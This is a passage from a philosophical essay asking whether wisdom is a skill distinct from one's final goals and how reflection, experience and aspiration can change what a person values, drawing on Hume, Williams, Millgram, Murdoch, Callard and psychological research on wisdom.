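His better argument contrasts two characters who fail in opposite ways. A *clever fool* is good at getting whatever he wants but never considers what sort of life he is leading. A *vicious non-fool* has considered this and devotes himself to wealth or reputation because he wrongly believes that people should live that way. Both characters seem possible, so we can at least describe skill at getting things separately from thought about what to live for. Imagined characters cannot show whether these are separate abilities in real people,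 which is a question for psychology.

Hacker-Wright's example of a vicious non-fool is the young Augustine, who tells the story in his *Confessions*. At 31 he was walking through Milan, sick with anxiety about a speech in which he would flatter the emperor with lies, when he passed a cheerful, drunken beggar. It struck him that the beggar was happier than he was and had come by his pleasure more honestly, since he had earned his wine by wishing people good day. Augustine eventually gave up his career, though not immediately.

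One could read Augustine as reasoning about the means to an end. He wanted to be a good man, good men do not lie, and his profession required lying. But Hacker-Wright, following the philosopher Talbot Brewer, denies that Augustine was only filling in the details of a goal he already had. He may once have thought that being good simply meant becoming a famous orator, and he needed some years of that life to see what was wrong with it. The story also helps answer the objection that if wisdom required reflection on the good life, only philosophers could be wise, because anybody unhappy at work might have the thoughts Augustine had in the street.

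### The case for wisdom as a skill

Psychologists have often treated wisdom as how well people handle problems that have no clear answer. Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin, who began this research in the 1980s, defined it as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. Other teams defined it differently, so in 2019 researchers formed a task force to agree on a common model, which Igor Grossmann and colleagues published in 2020. *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2022) describes the wise person in this model as someone who looks at a problem from several points of view, balances them, fits the solution to the situation, and recognises the limits of their own knowledge. These habits are forms of *metacognition*, the monitoring and managing of one's own thinking.

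There is a good case that wisdom is only a higher kind of cleverness. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether their father should move to a nursing home. One is certain that he should and listens to nobody. The other asks him what he wants, considers how his illness might develop, wonders whether tiredness is affecting her judgment, and suggests trying a home for a month. Most people would call the second sister wiser without needing to know her final goals. Both sisters may love their father equally, but the second has a skill that would help almost anyone with almost any goal, so it counts as a capability. This view would also explain why people who disagree about what matters most can recognise one another as wise.

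Metacognition might explain some changes in final goals. A woman who monitors her own thinking closely may notice that she took over an ambition from her parents and never examined it. But noticing this is not enough to change the goal. A robot vacuum that could inspect its own software would find that its goal came from its designers, and it would keep cleaning. The discovery unsettles the woman only because she already thinks an ambition needs some justification beyond the fact that she has it.

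The task force treated wisdom as more than metacognition. In its short definition, it called this metacognition "morally-grounded", and its model includes moral aspirations: balancing one's own interests with other people's, pursuing the truth, and recognising a shared humanity with outsiders. These aspirations are half of the model, so anyone who thinks wisdom is purely a skill has to reject that half.

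In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) object that even the full model includes too little about morality and emotion. They note that Grossmann himself has called its moral part "underspecified". They prefer a version of Aristotle's practical wisdom, in which a person's moral aims and emotions shape her decision and move her to carry it out. When honesty to one friend would mean disloyalty to another, practical wisdom lets her weigh the two and then act. To show why motivation matters, they cite earlier research in which people's level of moral reasoning was only weakly related to what they did.

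That finding counts against treating wisdom as reasoning alone, since someone who reasons well but does not act is not very wise. But it does not show that Aristotle's concept closes the gap between reasoning and action. Kristjánsson and colleagues, who have developed their own measure of practical wisdom, call their article an interim report and allow that psychologists may need a third model.

### What the tests of wisdom measure

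If wisdom were simply intelligence applied to life, people who do well on intelligence tests should also do well on tests of wisdom. Psychologists have two main performance tests of wisdom. In the Berlin method, participants think aloud about a short problem, such as a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters score the answer for factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to deal with it, attention to the person's circumstances, tolerance of different values, and handling of uncertainty. In Grossmann's wise-reasoning task, participants read a longer account of a conflict, such as a letter to an advice column, and say how they think it will unfold and why. Raters score whether they take the perspectives of the people involved, expect change, consider several outcomes, admit what they do not know, and look for compromise and a resolution.

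Self-report questionnaires are cheaper, but people who lack wisdom may not know it. On the widely used Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, people with higher scores also tended to describe themselves in flattering ways on other tests (a correlation of 0.27).

Dong and colleagues combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 samples. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

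| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All wisdom measures and intelligence | 0.115 | 0.061 to 0.170 |
| Performance tests of wisdom and intelligence | 0.148 | 0.091 to 0.205 |
| Self-report questionnaires and intelligence | 0.034 | −0.046 to 0.113 |
| Berlin method and intelligence | 0.224 | 0.168 to 0.280 |
| Grossmann's task and intelligence | 0.046 | −0.014 to 0.107 |
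| All wisdom measures and crystallised intelligence | 0.213 | 0.150 to 0.276 |
| All wisdom measures and fluid intelligence | 0.065 | 0.003 to 0.127 |

Crystallised intelligence is acquired knowledge, which psychologists test with questions such as those on vocabulary. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, such as completing a pattern of shapes. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other. That share is about 1 per cent for all the measures together and about 5 per cent for the Berlin method. The Berlin figure may be higher because raters give credit for knowledge, and because people with large vocabularies probably give fuller answers.

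So intelligence test scores only weakly predict scores on tests of wisdom. This is evidence against the idea that wisdom is just general intelligence, but wisdom could still be a capability of some other kind. Singing, for example, would still be a skill if good singers turned out to have ordinary intelligence scores. An intelligence test score is also not the same as skill at planning and prediction in real life, which is closer to what Bostrom meant by intelligence. Wisdom could even require a minimum of intelligence and the correlation would still be weak if most participants had more than the minimum.

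The tests may also be poor. Dong and colleagues report that different wisdom measures usually correlate with each other at only 0.20 to 0.40, much less than expected if they all measured the same thing. Random error in a test pulls its correlations towards zero. The observed correlation between wisdom and intelligence will be about *r* × √(*ab*), where *r* is the true correlation and *a* and *b* are the reliabilities of the two tests. If the wisdom tests all measured one trait with a reliability of 0.30, the middle of that range, and the intelligence tests were perfect, the observed correlation of 0.115 would imply a true correlation of 0.115 / √0.30, or about 0.21, which is still far from 1.

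But the wisdom tests may well measure different things, in which case no such correction makes sense. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (2022) argues for this view. It divides wisdom into six components, including concern for others, regulation of emotion and metacognition, and shows that each theory covers a different selection of them. Most participants in this research also came from rich Western countries, so other populations might produce different figures.

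### A swindler, an uncle and a campaign manager

A swindler who befriends lonely widowers might listen closely, see things from their side, know what he can't predict, and change his plans when he needs to. If wisdom were only skill at managing one's own thinking, he would be wise. Aristotle would call him clever, and the task force would presumably not count him as wise, because he lacks moral aspirations.

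Wisdom tests might not exclude a swindler. They score what people say about invented cases, and he would lose nothing by giving a thoughtful answer about a stranger's quarrel. Dong and colleagues found no significant correlation between performance on wisdom tests and agreeableness, the personality trait closest to kindness (average correlation 0.04). In *How to measure wisdom*, a study of five measures, scores on the Berlin method had almost no correlation with empathy (−0.01). People seem to be able to do well on these tests without being especially kind, though neither result shows that swindlers do well.

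Someone who thinks that wisdom is a skill could say that the swindler has it, and that we refuse to call him wise only because we disapprove of him. Swartwood would reply that "wise" describes how people ought to be, so a trait that nobody should aspire to is not wisdom. I.Q. scores and raters' marks cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the word is for. Aristotle would say that the swindler is mistaken about what is worth having and that his character keeps him from seeing it, and this criticism does not depend on whether we call him wise.

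A kind but incompetent man lends his savings to a nephew with a gambling habit and mixes up his wife's medicines while trying to nurse her. He wants good things for other people, but hardly anyone would call him wise. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom requires cleverness and that no one is fully good without practical wisdom, so on his view this man isn't fully good either. The man could become wiser by learning to judge borrowers and read labels, without changing what he wants. At least part of growing wiser is therefore growing more capable.

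A campaign manager who has won nine elections is harder to classify. She understands voters who are nothing like her, doubts her own forecasts and adapts quickly, but she has barely spoken to her daughter in ten years. Swartwood holds that a wise person knows what to do all things considered, not just what would serve one particular goal. By that standard she is an excellent strategist but not wise.

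A defender of the skill view can explain much of what has gone wrong. Perhaps the manager does want to know her daughter but keeps putting it off. Hacker-Wright, drawing on Tenenbaum, describes a philosopher who chooses each day to compose music instead of finishing a paper. No single choice is foolish, but when the deadline passes he has failed to get something he wanted. The manager may be failing in the same way, and managing her time and attention better would help. Or she may be too fixed on her goal to notice what is in front of her. Hacker-Wright suspects this of some seminary students in a well-known experiment, who hurried past a stranger in need on their way to give a talk.

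But perhaps she has looked honestly at her life and found that she wants to win elections and does not care about her daughter at all. Then she is neglecting none of her own goals, and nobody could fault how she manages her own thinking. To call her unwise, one would have to say that her daughter is worth caring about whether or not she cares, and that she has failed to see this.

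## How understanding can change what a person wants for its own sake

If the campaign manager really does not care about her daughter, it is hard to think of anything her brother could tell her that would make her care. If he pointed out that reporters have begun asking why she never goes home, she might visit every month, but only to protect the campaign. He might describe how lonely her daughter has been, but that would move her only if she already cared. A famous eighteenth-century argument implies that no amount of information or reasoning could make her care.

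### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume tried to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Applied to final goals, his argument is roughly as follows.

1. Reasoning discovers abstract relations, as in mathematics, or it discovers causes and effects.
2. No discovery of either kind moves a person to act unless she already wants something that it bears on.
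3. If she does want something, reasoning can show her how to get it, and she then wants the means as well.
4. So any desire that reasoning gives her is for a means to something she already wanted.
5. Understanding therefore cannot give her a new final goal.

One of Hume's examples is a merchant who adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he cared nothing for debts or money, the arithmetic would be just as correct but would not motivate him. Hume concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions", using "passions" to mean desires and emotions of every kind.

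Hume also held that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent anything and so cannot be false. He wrote that a man's anger no more refers to something else than his height does. This is hard to accept, since people are nearly always angry at someone for something. But Hume could drop that comparison and still say that beliefs, unlike desires, are supposed to fit the world. If so, a man who would let the world perish to spare his finger a scratch has made no mistake in reasoning.

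Hume's argument allows that a person can acquire a new desire by learning something. A woman who tastes a mango for the first time may want mangoes from then on. Hume thought that the prospect of pleasure produces desires all the time, and he would deny only that she reasoned her way to this one. On his view the taste caused her desire, much as the electrodes caused the Dutch patient's love of Johnny Cash. The dispute is therefore about whether there is anything between working out the means to a goal and simply having one's goals altered by some cause.

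Some philosophers, known as externalists, reject the premise that a discovery moves only people who already want something relevant. They think that a reason is a feature of the situation that makes an action worth choosing, and that seeing it can create a new motive (Wallace and Kiesewetter, *Practical Reason*, 2024). They compare this with belief, since someone who sees good evidence that it is raining normally comes to believe it without first wanting to believe whatever the evidence supports. Perhaps people can respond to reasons for action just as directly. The externalists may be right, but the comparison does not show how the manager would come to see such a reason if she now sees none.

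### Williams's wider version

Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons* (1979), agreed with Hume that deliberation has to start from what a person already cares about, but he rejected the idea that deliberation only finds ways to get it. He pointed out that merely discovering that one thing causes another is not yet practical reasoning, a point he credited to the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who wrote the paper *Deliberation is of Ends*.

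For Williams, a person deliberates from everything that can motivate her, including desires, loyalties, habits of evaluation, patterns of emotion and long-term projects. She can find out that a belief behind a desire is false, as when a man who wants a gin and tonic learns that the glass he is about to pour tonic into contains petrol. She can arrange her time so that two goals fit together. If they won't fit, she can ask which matters more to her, even without a common unit for measuring them. She can also imagine what it would be like to get what she wants, which may remove the desire or create a new one.

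Williams did insist on a limit. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family tells him that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. A rousing speech from his relatives might make him want to enlist, but that would not show that he had deliberated correctly. Williams thought the family is wrong to say that Owen has a reason if nothing he cares about could lead him, by deliberation, to join.

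It is not always clear what counts as deliberation. Williams wrote that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". According to *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, this vagueness arises partly because deliberation is guided by imagination rather than rules. Williams considered the vagueness a merit of his theory, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any change of heart might count as deliberation if the word is used loosely enough. Still, if even some of his examples are right, Hume's conclusion no longer follows, because a new goal could grow out of a person's earlier motives without being a means to satisfying them.

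### When a deeper desire explains something

A defender of Hume can reply, like the sceptic about the conformist, that a deeper goal was there all along. Elijah Millgram, in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), shows how easily this reply can be overused. Suppose a man wants a blender, but decides on reflection that he wants a food processor instead. Buying a food processor is not a way of getting a blender, so the defender says that the man really wanted a smart new appliance for his counter. Then the man decides to buy expensive spices, and the defender has to say that he really wanted excitement in the kitchen. If he keeps changing his mind, the supposed desire becomes more and more general, until it is a desire for happiness. But Millgram calls happiness a dummy goal, because nobody can look for the means to it before deciding what it would consist of.

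Sometimes, though, a person does have a deeper desire. Williams mentions a man who needs medicine but denies any interest in his health. People who tell him he has a reason to take it may suspect that at some level he wants to be well, and they could check whether he wears a seat belt or worries about a cough. A deeper desire explains a change if there is some sign of it apart from the change, and if someone who knew of the desire and what the person was about to learn could have predicted roughly what he would want afterwards. If we infer the desire only from the change, and would have inferred a different desire from the opposite change, we are redescribing the change without explaining it.

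### Eight corrections

Philosophers who look to an idealised self to find out what a person values have very different kinds of correction in mind.

| The person now | What happens | The result |
|---|---|---|
| A man tries to make his puppy happy | He learns that it is a simple robot with no feelings | He stops trying |
| A woman is passionate about a cause | She learns that her passion comes from wanting to impress a friend | She rejects the passion |
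| A woman tries to raise the average level of happiness | She sees some odd implications of her view | She tries to raise the total instead |
| A man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, knowing that the money could save several lives | He vividly imagines those lives | He gives the money away |
| A man trapped under a boulder can't bring himself to cut off his hand, though he will otherwise die | He reflects calmly | He wants himself to do it |
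| A traveller prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | She sees that she keeps paying to swap tickets | She puts the cities in order |
| A man thinks he may not let a child drown to save his suit, may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and can see no relevant difference | He has to give up one of the three | He decides there is a difference |
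| A woman wants a colleague to fail and suffer | She reflects on the desire | She wishes she did not have it |

Only the puppy's owner has plainly made a mistake about means. He wanted to make an animal happy, and his walks in the park didn't do that. The man under the boulder comes close, because cutting off his hand is a means of staying alive, but he already knows that. Everyone else in the table either already knows the facts about means or learns something that doesn't by itself determine what to want next. Even if the puppy's owner should defer to a better-informed self, giving idealised selves the same authority in the other seven cases needs a different argument, which is easy to overlook.

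### Goals that rest on a belief

Hume himself described the simplest way that learning can end a desire. A man wants a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and he stops wanting it as soon as someone convinces him that it isn't. His deeper desire is obviously for something delicious, and a different fruit would presumably satisfy it.

A person can lose a final goal in the same way. A woman has spent years defending her dead grandfather's reputation because she believes he hid refugees during a war. She does not do it for money or to make herself feel better. Then she finds a letter in an archive showing that he informed on them, and she no longer wants to defend him. A defender of Hume would say that she had always admired courage and had mistaken her grandfather for a brave man. This explains a good deal, since she admires other brave people and anyone who knew that could have predicted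 her dismay at the letter.

But her devotion to him was more than a case of admiring courage. She would not have accepted a different brave man in his place, the way the man would accept another fruit. Another granddaughter might also read the same letter and go on loving him. Her belief supported her devotion, but that does not make the devotion a means to something else. So new information can remove a final goal, though the goals she has left may well be ones she already had.

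### Desires that a person disowns

The woman who took up a cause to impress her friend has learned where her desire came from, but she may have no false beliefs about the cause itself, since the whales may really be in danger. By Hume's standard, her enthusiasm is not unreasonable, whatever its origin, if it rests on no false belief and leads to no useless action.

She may never have cared about whales, just as the lawyer may never have cared about prestige. If her enthusiasm fades whenever her friend loses interest, she wanted the friend's approval, and her final goal has not changed. But she may have joined to please her friend and then come to love whales, in which case she could learn how that love began and still keep it. Most people become attached to things for reasons that have little to do with the merits of those things. A man who loves his home town would have loved another had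 he grown up there, and he can know this without loving his own any less.

As with the ambition taken over from one's parents, such a discovery matters only to someone who already cares about something it conflicts with, such as making up her own mind. If that concern shows in the rest of her life, it explains why she objected, but it doesn't determine what she should care about once she has given up the cause.

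A person can also disown a desire without losing it. The woman who wishes she did not want her colleague to suffer may go on wanting it for years. Buckareff reports in a review, *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, that Millgram later argued that people cannot desire things at will, so her wish to be kinder will not immediately make her kinder. In the meantime, she can refuse to treat her malice as a reason to act. Hume counted benevolence among the calm passions that people mistake for reason, and he would say that hers is opposing a more violent passion. This describes her struggle fairly and assumes no hidden goal, since she plainly has both feelings.

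### Making a vague goal specific

People often know what they want only in outline. In Williams's example, someone wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would count as one. Dinner with old friends would be the entertaining evening itself, whereas a taxi might help to bring it about.

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, Wiggins (1980) found in Aristotle a distinction between means to a goal and constituents of it. A cloak is a means of keeping the body covered, while a constituent counts in itself as achieving the goal, wholly or in part. He read Aristotle as holding that finding and specifying the goal is partly an intellectual problem that belongs to practical wisdom. Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, objects that Aristotle reserved the word "deliberation" for practical matters within our power. But she accepts that people can reflect on a goal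 in other ways, including by specifying it, so her objection is mostly about Aristotle's terminology.

A father wants to be a good parent, and while his son is small he takes this to mean protecting him. When the boy is sixteen and wants to cycle across France with a friend, the father may decide that a good parent now lets his son take some risks, and come to value the boy's independence for its own sake. If he valued it only as a way to raise a successful adult, he would stop valuing it if he learned that cautious boys grow up to be more successful.

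The father has wanted to be a good parent throughout, as the sceptic can point out, and sixteen years of packed lunches show it. But someone who knew this could not have predicted whether he would let the boy go, because another father with the same desire might conclude that good parents forbid such trips. The general desire explains why the question mattered to him, and the answer he reached is a new final goal.

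This raises the worry that he specified the goal arbitrarily. Henry Richardson, whose book *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) is the fullest defence of this kind of reasoning, took the worry seriously. His earlier dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, notes that a person's other goals bear on how to specify any one of them. The father also cares about honesty, his wife's peace of mind and his son's friendships. A version of good parenthood that required him to read the boy's messages every night would fit badly with all three. These other goals rule out some versions but may still leave several, and then perhaps the father simply has to choose.

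### Settling a conflict

A Humean can explain many conflicts without supposing that any final goal changes. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe someone who gives up some leisure because it would interfere with her professional success, which matters more to her. She is balancing fixed goals, as an agent does when it calculates expected utility. A Humean can also easily explain the man under the boulder. He wants to live and dreads the knife, and calm reflection lets the wish to live prevail over the dread, which Hume called strength of mind.

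Other conflicts are harder because the person hasn't settled how much each preference matters. Like Omohundro's driver, the traveller cannot tell from the circle alone which preference to give up. The man with the suit is in a similar position. He could decide that the two cases differ, or he could keep his view that they are alike and conclude that he should stop buying suits, which would change his life far more.

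The woman who wanted to raise average happiness had treated this as her ultimate aim. Then she noticed that, by her standard, the birth of a happy child would make the world worse if the child were slightly less happy than average. She found this absurd and began to care about total happiness instead. She had always cared about people being happy, as her delight at her friends' babies may well show, and one could see the average as a clumsy attempt to express this. But her general concern did not specify either the average or the total. The total has odd implications too, since it can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose members all flourish. If she had met that example first, she might have kept the average as her aim.

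The same may be true of ordinary choices. A woman with a job offer abroad asks herself whether the job matters more than living near her brother. Williams thought she could ask this even though the two don't provide different amounts of some single good. She may discover that she cared more about her brother all along, or it may be that neither mattered more until she decided and built a life around the decision. The sceptic has to insist that every such choice reveals what already mattered more, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that.

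### Learning from experience what is worth wanting

The routes described so far rely mostly on thinking. Millgram argues that people also learn from experience what to want, much as they learn facts.

His main example is Michelle, who looked after indoor plants for a company that supplied them to offices. When one tree had lost almost all its leaves, she decided to save it because replacements were expensive and she saw keeping costs down as part of her job. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and she was thrilled. She came to want to tend trees for their own sake, then more generally to bring living things back to health, and she decided that her next job would involve such work.

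Millgram compares Michelle's pleasure to seeing milk in a refrigerator. Someone who sees the milk is convinced it is there without inferring it from anything else. Similarly, he argues, pleasure in an activity is an immediate judgement that it is worth doing. Both kinds of judgement can be wrong. A conjuring trick can mislead someone about what is there, and pleasure from a drug can mislead an addict about what is worth doing. But someone who has made enough of these judgements can generalise, and Millgram thinks Michelle generalised from one tree to reviving living things.

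Millgram argues that Michelle's pleasure was a sign and not her goal, so he rejects the objection that she wanted pleasure all along and discovered a new source of it. Similarly, people who investigate something usually end up more convinced than they were, but they were looking for the truth. Someone who only wanted convictions could spend his days with persuasive salesmen, but he would stop believing them once he knew that this was what he was doing. If Michelle found out that a colleague had secretly replaced the dying tree with a healthy one, she would probably be disappointed, because she had wanted to save the tree. If she had wanted only pleasure, she would have nothing to complain about, since she had been thrilled.

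Buckareff describes a subtler objection, which draws on the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Someone who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness predicts, by ordinary reasoning about facts, that he will enjoy the next one. When he later wants a beer of that sort, the prediction tells him what to order, and Hume could explain all of this. Millgram answers that the explanation needs a desire that matches the prediction, and that a person in an unfamiliar part of life may not have one yet. Buckareff is not sure this answer is enough, because the conclusions people draw from experience often look like predictions.

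The objection seems right for beer but is much weaker for Michelle. Nothing suggests that she wanted to revive living things before she encountered the tree. She must have been disposed to enjoy reviving them, but people can have a disposition without a matching desire, as when they are disposed to catch colds without wanting to.

A Humean who grants all this can still say that the experience caused Michelle's new goal without justifying it, since the Dutch patient's new love also began with something he enjoyed. Millgram can answer that pleasure is evidence only when it responds to whether the thing is really desirable, and that the patient's pleasure depended on his stimulators. That answer assumes that some things are desirable for a person whether or not she wants them, which Hume would not accept. Although the two sides disagree about whether Michelle's change was reasonable, they can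 agree that it happened and that it gave her a new final goal.

### Looking again

In the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch's best-known example, a woman thinks her son has married beneath him. She considers her daughter-in-law vulgar, noisy and childish, but has always treated her impeccably. The woman is also intelligent and capable of self-criticism. She suspects she is snobbish, knows she is jealous, and resolves to look again. Gradually she comes to see her daughter-in-law as spontaneous, cheerful and delightfully youthful. Murdoch adds that the daughter-in-law may by now be living abroad or dead, so the change can only be in the mother-in-law.

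The mother-in-law need not have learned a new fact, like the fact that the fruit was not delicious. She may remember the same loud laugh at the same dinner and now think of it as high spirits. If "vulgar" was a mistake, it was a mistake about what the girl's behaviour amounted to. *Iris Murdoch*, a study of Murdoch's moral thought, explains that Murdoch identified goodness with seeing people undistorted by one's fears, expectations or wishes about them. On that view, the mother-in-law had failed to see something that was there.

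Murdoch's story is mainly about how the mother-in-law sees her daughter-in-law, but her goals can change too. She was polite to a girl she thought vulgar for her son's sake, and may now want the girl to be happy for the girl's own sake. The Humean will say that the mother-in-law always wanted to be fair, and there is good evidence of this, since she was uneasy about her snobbery before she saw anything to admire. But the wish to be fair explains only why she looked again, not what she found. A fair-minded woman might look again at a different daughter-in-law and conclude that her first opinion was right.

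A more awkward objection is that her feelings changed first and the flattering words came later. She may have grown tired of silently disapproving of her son's choice of wife and talked herself into liking her. The story alone doesn't rule this out, and to tell such cases from genuine insight, we need some account of which changes are improvements.

The man with $10,000 also comes to see things differently, though he learns no new facts. He already knew that the money would save lives, and then he pictured the people it would save. Perhaps he had always cared about strangers' lives, and picturing them made that concern harder to ignore. His past might show whether he had. If he had often given money away after reading about famines, that deeper desire explains what he did. If he had never shown any interest in strangers, imagination probably created a new desire, as Williams thought it could.

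### The conformist, step by step

Flint's conformist could go through all of this in a few years. At the start, he wants to do what people in his town do, and he wants it for its own sake. He also has a friend from school and a vague idea that he should be a good neighbour.

| What he learns | Which goal changes | Whether a fixed-goal agent could do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Parish records show that the town's "ancient" customs are about ninety years old | He stops wanting to keep an ancient tradition alive, because there isn't one | Yes. A vacuum stops heading for a room when it learns that the room does not exist |
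| He remembers that he began copying everyone at the age of eight, after his class laughed at his coat | He disowns the wish to be like everyone else, though he still feels it | It could learn where its goal came from, but that would give it no reason to reject the goal |
| The town shuns his friend for marrying a divorced woman, and he sees that he had confused being a good neighbour with pleasing the neighbours | He comes to value standing by people in trouble | Only if its designers had supplied the possible meanings of "good neighbour" and a rule for choosing between them |
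| He visits the friend after dark, which satisfies both custom and loyalty until the friend dies and the funeral is at noon | He goes, and from then on loyalty counts for more with him than custom | It could go to the funeral, but only if its utility function already ranked loyalty higher |
| He helps the widow with her orchard and finds that he loves working beside someone with whom he can speak freely | He wants frank company for its own sake | It could learn that such company leads to something it already values |
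| He had thought the widow brazen and now sees that she is brave. He also notices that the custom of bringing bread to a mourner lets shy people be kind | He cares about her for her own sake, and values the bread because it comforts her | It could sort people into new categories, but would value them only as its utility function directs |

By the end he still brings bread to funerals, but he would break a custom that hurt people. This is close to the growth Flint hoped for, and he didn't have to get better at conforming to achieve it.

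A sceptic could say that he was loyal and kind all along. To some extent he must have been, since he visited his friend in the dark long before he dared to go at noon. Williams would add that deliberation could not have led him to the funeral without some such motive. But he started with loyalty to one schoolfriend, which did not yet include the widow, the orchard or a liking for frank talk. Someone who knew him well at thirty might have predicted that he would find it hard to abandon his friend, but could hardly have predicted the rest.

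The vacuum has one goal and an exact measure of success, so it lacks what made these changes possible. If the conformist had wanted only to conform, and had always known exactly what that required, he would still have stayed at home on the day of the funeral, even after reading the parish records and remembering the coat.

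## Choosing values one does not yet hold

The conformist came to want other things after he went to a funeral and helped in an orchard, but he never set out to change. Other people try to change what they value. A student who finds classical music boring may sign up for a course because she hopes to love it one day. She is trying to acquire a final goal she doesn't have, and it is hard to say what reason she could have for that. If she already loved music for its own sake, she would hardly need to learn to love it, but if she doesn't, its worth seems unable to motivate her.

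The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort *aspiration*, working to acquire a value one does not yet fully hold. In *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, Callard (2017) uses "valuing" to mean more than believing that something is good. A person who values opera also has feelings about it, sees it as a source of reasons to act, and thinks those feelings and reasons are warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable, but it doesn't matter much to her, and her friends would be baffled if she went to Germany to hear some.

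### A dilemma about changing oneself

In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) discusses an argument that aspiration is impossible. She adapts it from Galen Strawson, who argued that nobody is morally responsible for anything because nobody creates their own character.

1. When a person acquires a value, either it follows from values she already had or it does not.
2. If it follows, she has only worked out the implications of who she already was.
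3. If it does not follow, nothing she valued led her to it, so it came by accident or from outside.
4. In that case something changed her, but she did not change herself.
5. So nobody can give herself a genuinely new value.

Callard borrows an example from the philosopher Jean Hampton to illustrate someone who only works out who he already was. An investment banker had wanted to be a clown as a teenager, but his parents disapproved, so he went to MIT, then Silicon Valley, then Wall Street, before quitting to go to clown school. This took courage, but he had very little to learn, because he had known what he wanted since his teens. The Dutch patient who fell in love with Johnny Cash's music is at the other extreme, because his love was new but came from the electrodes.

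Mixed cases, where some of a person's existing values support the new one and others oppose it, don't obviously avoid the problem. Suppose a man loves his country and hates violence, and when war comes he decides that loving his country requires him to value soldiering. He could have given up some of his patriotism instead. If he didn't because his country mattered more to him, he was applying a ranking he already had. If neither mattered more and he just picked, the result was luck. His years of effort don't help either, since we can ask where he got the love of country that drove them. If we keep asking, we arrive at a small child who was in no position to create anything.

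Even if this argument is sound, people can still acquire new final goals. Michelle, who came to love reviving plants, may have wanted something quite new. The argument implies only that she did not bring about the change herself.

### The earlier self answers to the later one

Callard thinks the dilemma combines two reasonable demands. The new self must contain a value that does not depend on the old self's values, or nothing new has happened. The two selves must also depend on each other in some way, or the change is not the person's own work. These demands conflict only if the dependence has to run forwards, so that the old self sets the standard for the new one. Philosophers usually assume it does. Joseph Raz, for instance, compared taking up a goal to making a promise, which binds the person who has to keep it later.

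In Callard's account, the aspirant looks up to the person she hopes to become, tries to understand her, and judges her own present efforts by that person's standard. She does not approve a future self in advance and then construct it. Callard holds that a music student's present wishes, not her future self, cause her to enrol and practise. Her future self provides the standard by which those wishes count as good or poor attempts at loving music.

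The aspirant also needs a reason she can act on now. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard introduced a kind of reason she calls *proleptic* because it anticipates a better reason that will replace it. Part of it appeals to the person as she is, such as the prospect of a good grade, and only the person she is becoming will fully understand the rest.

### How the music student gets there

In September, the student and the man at the next desk both want a good grade and would like to seem cultured. He would gladly take the grade without learning to appreciate anything, but she would not. She is a little embarrassed that grades matter to her at all.

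By November she is going to concerts, but she finds it difficult. She arranges to meet a friend there so that she can't back out and watch a film instead. She promises herself chocolate if she gets to the end of a symphony, and she pinches herself to stay awake. Music lovers do none of this, and Callard observes that pinching yourself is a sign that you don't appreciate the music. Her pinching counts as a response to the music's value only because she does it so that one day she can listen without it.

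In the spring the student notices that a tune from the opening has returned, slower and in the cellos, and she plays the movement again although nobody assigned it. She still relies on her teacher to tell her whether she is hearing what is in the music, but less each month. Some years later she is disappointed when she has to miss a performance, and she plays her favourite recordings to her children. She can now say what she was after in that first class and how little she understood it then.

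If music had only been a means to the grade, her interest would have ended with the course. She also did more than make a vague goal specific, as the father did when he worked out what being a good parent required. Someone who wants an entertaining evening can finish his work in the afternoon before choosing the entertainment, because he already knows why he wants the evening free. Callard's student, if pressed, would admit that she doesn't really know why she is taking the class, or even why she bought the bus pass to get there.

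Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, agrees that people do all this but sees no need for a new kind of reason. He used to detest running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and meeting a challenge, so he kept at it and tried to make himself enjoy it. Running became easier, which removed a reason against it. He also discovered satisfactions he had not known were there, such as holding his course despite the pain. Eventually he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons to run at every point, though these changed over time. Nor does he think the music student's vagueness calls for a new kind of reason, since people rarely understand everything about what they are doing. A man arguing with a friend about who was at fault may know that this is the subject of the argument but have no idea how much old jealousy is driving him.

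Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, complains that Callard's aspirants never seem to want the thing they are pursuing. Callard's music student respects music but takes no pleasure in it. Callard often mentions that aspirants partly grasp the new value, but Wolfson thinks this grasp is missing from Callard's explanation of their reasons, which contains only a placeholder for a grasp they will have later. If the student enjoys a few bars at the start, there is much less to explain, because she can pursue music on the suspicion that there is more of what she liked.

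Wolfson and Katsafanas seem to be right about this, and their point suggests a simpler answer to the dilemma. The third premise is false because a person can acquire a value that doesn't follow from what she already cared about without acquiring it by accident. She may have had some sense of the value and pursued it for reasons she had at the time. Callard says much the same when she writes of someone who has an inkling of a value.

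Callard's reversal still describes something a list of changing reasons leaves out, which is that the student treats her present taste as something that may need correcting. If she enjoys only the loud parts and her teacher raises an eyebrow, she wonders what she is missing. The vacuum that turned down the engineer's offer instead scored the new goal by the old one. Callard remembers that when she took up classics in her twenties, she let the value of classics determine her attitude to many of her older projects.

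### A decision table with a blank in it

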